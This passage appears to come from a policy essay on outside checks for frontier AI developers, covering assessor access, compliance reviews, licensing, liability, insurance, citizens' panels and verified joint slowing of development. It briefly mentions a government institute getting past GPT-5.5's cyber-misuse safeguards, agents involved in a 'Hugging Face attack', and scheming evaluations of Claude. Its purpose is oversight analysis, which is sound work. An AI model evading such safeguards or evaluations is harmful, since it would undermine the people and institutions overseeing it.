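None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives Apollo some protection.

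Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale and was one of the two researchers who found the agents on the wiki, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Ordinary employees learn about problems from colleagues' conversations, and the staff who noticed the warning signs in May might have mentioned them on Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has provided useful access for particular projects but not what Altman promised.

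Other evaluators face similar limits. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In February, Apollo Research declined to give an opinion on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Scheming research*), and Anthropic released the model anyway.

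Outside review can still expose a weak argument and help readers judge how much weight to give its conclusion. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the formal tests were no longer hard enough for the model.

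### Third-party compliance reviews

A compliance review would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, which the company's four assessors will not do. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass a compliance review even if its framework were too weak to rely on.

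A written policy shows only what a company intended, so reviewers first have to turn general promises into things they can check. If a framework promises strong protection for model weights, for example, a reviewer might translate this into a rule that two people must approve every copy, then compare the approval records with the computer logs and interview the staff involved.

Homewood and colleagues let companies choose how strict an outside review to adopt. In the lightest version, an accounting firm reads documents about how the company governs itself, and the company only has to announce that a review took place. In the fullest version, accountants and technical specialists visit every year, examine internal systems as well as documents, and publish a summary. The company then delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. The White House accord permits either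 version.

Letting more people see a developer's systems could make theft easier. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services learned of a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive (METR). Companies can reduce the risk by keeping documents in a supervised room, recording which files each reviewer opens and giving nobody access to everything. Banks already let outsiders review their security, and a good reviewer may find a weakness before an attacker can exploit it.

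The problem of who chooses the reviewer is harder for developers to fix voluntarily. Gujarat's experiment suggests paying reviewers from a common fund and assigning them at random, which a company is unlikely to do alone. In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, its recommendations for how outsiders should evaluate models. OpenAI has relevant experience, but someone else should set the standard for judging OpenAI.

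### Power to halt development

Most evaluators can only advise. Under a licensing system, a developer must show a regulator that a model is safe enough before going ahead, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. To get a court order, the government must show that the model is too dangerous. The difference is greatest when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because the developer then cannot get a license, but the government cannot get an order to stop it either.

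Delays do more harm under licensing because they affect safe models too. The GPT-5.6 example used invented figures of $200 million in benefits from each week of a model's use and $50 billion in losses from a major cyberattack. On those figures, if a regulator held 20 models a year for four weeks each, the public would lose $16 billion in benefits. Licensing would have to cut the yearly probability of such an attack by at least 32 percentage points to be worthwhile. If only the three most capable models needed a licence, the loss would be $2.4 billion and a cut of about five points would be enough. A licence should therefore cover few models, chosen by how dangerous they could be.

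In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise in which the government would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release, according to CSO Online (2026). This would produce information quickly and limit political interference. But if a test revealed a serious danger, the company would still decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge stop a model, but only if the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

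To cover models that stay inside a company, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, the regulator would also need authority over training and internal use.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which shows that its reach depends heavily on how it defines a precursor. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

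People with the power to halt AI might abuse it. An administration that tried to punish Anthropic for criticising it could use licensing for the same purpose, and more quietly. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder, as would a regulator whose members the president can't easily dismiss. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it. These protections would not stop every abuse, but companies also have the power to halt or continue, and they have no duty to explain their decision to a judge.

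### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it happens. This causes little delay because it leaves the developer free to act. Lawyers can also use a lawsuit to obtain documents that no voluntary evaluator would see.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far outside checks can go. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety while testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. He says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents and that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions from his office (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*,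 2026). OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has been open about the incident.

The lawsuit is also limited evidence that a government can act against a developer even when it benefits financially from AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives the state good reason to be lenient, but its attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, still sued.

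Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If an accident caused $2 million of damage, and accidents like it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the punitive damages would be $100 million, the expected value of that larger loss. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Estimating that probability would be difficult, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which would be $20 million in this case. A legislature would probably have to authorise the $100 million.

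Compulsory insurance is another answer. The developer pays the insurer, as it would an auditor, but the insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless companies more. American nuclear operators must insure each site, and all of them contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than its policy covers. The policy and the contributions together provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the operators' liability. That would pay for a serious accident but for only 0.16% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums. Insurance is better suited to cyberattacks and other harms that happen often enough to measure.

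### Publicly owned AI

A government could also build its own models. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are public. Senate Bill 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California. Taxpayers pay for such projects, and public institutions can see everything about the models they build.

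Public ownership would help mainly by training experts who don't depend on the companies and by letting academics study large models without asking for permission. It doesn't directly restrain private developers. Matching the most advanced models would be extremely expensive, but a smaller public laboratory could still develop better safety tests.

A state that owned the most capable model might use it for surveillance or to win an AI race. The Swiss arrangement reduces this danger because universities run the project and anyone can inspect the result. Publishing everything would be much riskier for a model that could help someone build a weapon, so a public laboratory developing the most capable models would need secrecy and outside checks of its own.

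### Citizens' panels

Evaluators can estimate a risk, but they have no special right to decide whether the public should accept it. A citizens' panel brings together people chosen by lottery to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and the government promised to respond to each recommendation. The panel's 99 members spent five weekends on the subject, and voters later approved a change along the lines the panel recommended.

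AI developers have run looser exercises, mostly surveys. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise with 1,000 Americans, roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's existing rules for Claude. A research model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and was about equally capable. In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test methods of public input. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some passages in its published rules for model behavior in response, but rejected other suggestions.

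Public input has changed how chatbots answer questions. But the companies did not ask the participants whether to release a dangerous model, how fast to develop the next one or who should audit it. The public's interests and the companies' are most likely to differ on these decisions.

A company that chose the questions and the experts could use a panel to make its own plans look democratic. An independent organiser could prevent much of this by publishing the evidence and letting members call their own witnesses. Panels are also too slow for an emergency. They are better at setting standards in advance for a regulator to apply quickly, such as how much risk it may accept in return for faster medical research.

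### Slowing down together

Most of these arrangements act on one developer at a time, and in the race models, one company's caution often achieves little. Developers could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could count as such an agreement. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

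On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slowing AI. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because American courts don't accept similar statements or conduct by competitors as sufficient proof. But even a weak case can lead lawyers to advise executives not to talk to each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow discussions about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

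There are good reasons not to exempt the AI industry entirely from antitrust law. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. AI developers could likewise agree to slow safety spending, or use meetings about pacing to protect their prices. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

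A government could supervise the agreement instead. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether it could cover an agreement to pace AI development, since the act exists to support national defence. Congress could remove the doubt by setting the limit itself, because complying with a law is not an antitrust conspiracy.

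Any agreement would need a way to catch cheats. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training and see whether it leads from one copy to the next. They would also inspect a sample of chips to check that the developer had recorded all its training. If 5% of the chips were doing forbidden work, inspecting 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

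The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and can recognise forbidden work. A secret data centre would invalidate it, and companies can also advance by finding better methods that need fewer chips. Inspectors would therefore need records of chip sales and some access to research plans, and employees who report a hidden project would need protection. The United States and China would each also worry that inspectors were spies.

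Slowing down would postpone benefits, and some patients would die waiting for treatments that faster AI development might have found. That is a serious harm even if the danger from AI is real. Limiting only new frontier training would reduce it, because doctors and scientists could still use existing models. An agreement to slow down could also expire on a fixed date unless the participants renewed it, so supporters would have to show that the extra time was making AI safer.

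### Which failure each arrangement addresses

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | A company hides a danger it knows about | Dangers the company has not noticed |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers ignore or suppress a warning | Staff who fear an informal blacklist |
| Outside evaluation | A company misjudges or misdescribes its models | Anything outside the agreed scope |
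| Compliance reviews | A company breaks its own safety framework | A framework that is too weak |
| Licensing and court orders | A company continues despite a serious danger | Dangers that officials cannot judge or choose to ignore |
| Liability and insurance | A company ignores harm to outsiders | Losses too large for anyone to pay |
| Publicly owned AI | Government depends on companies for expertise | What private developers do |
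| Citizens' panels | Decisions do not reflect what the public would accept | Emergencies, and companies that ignore the advice |
| Joint slowing | A cautious company loses ground to a careless one | Secret projects and developers outside the agreement |
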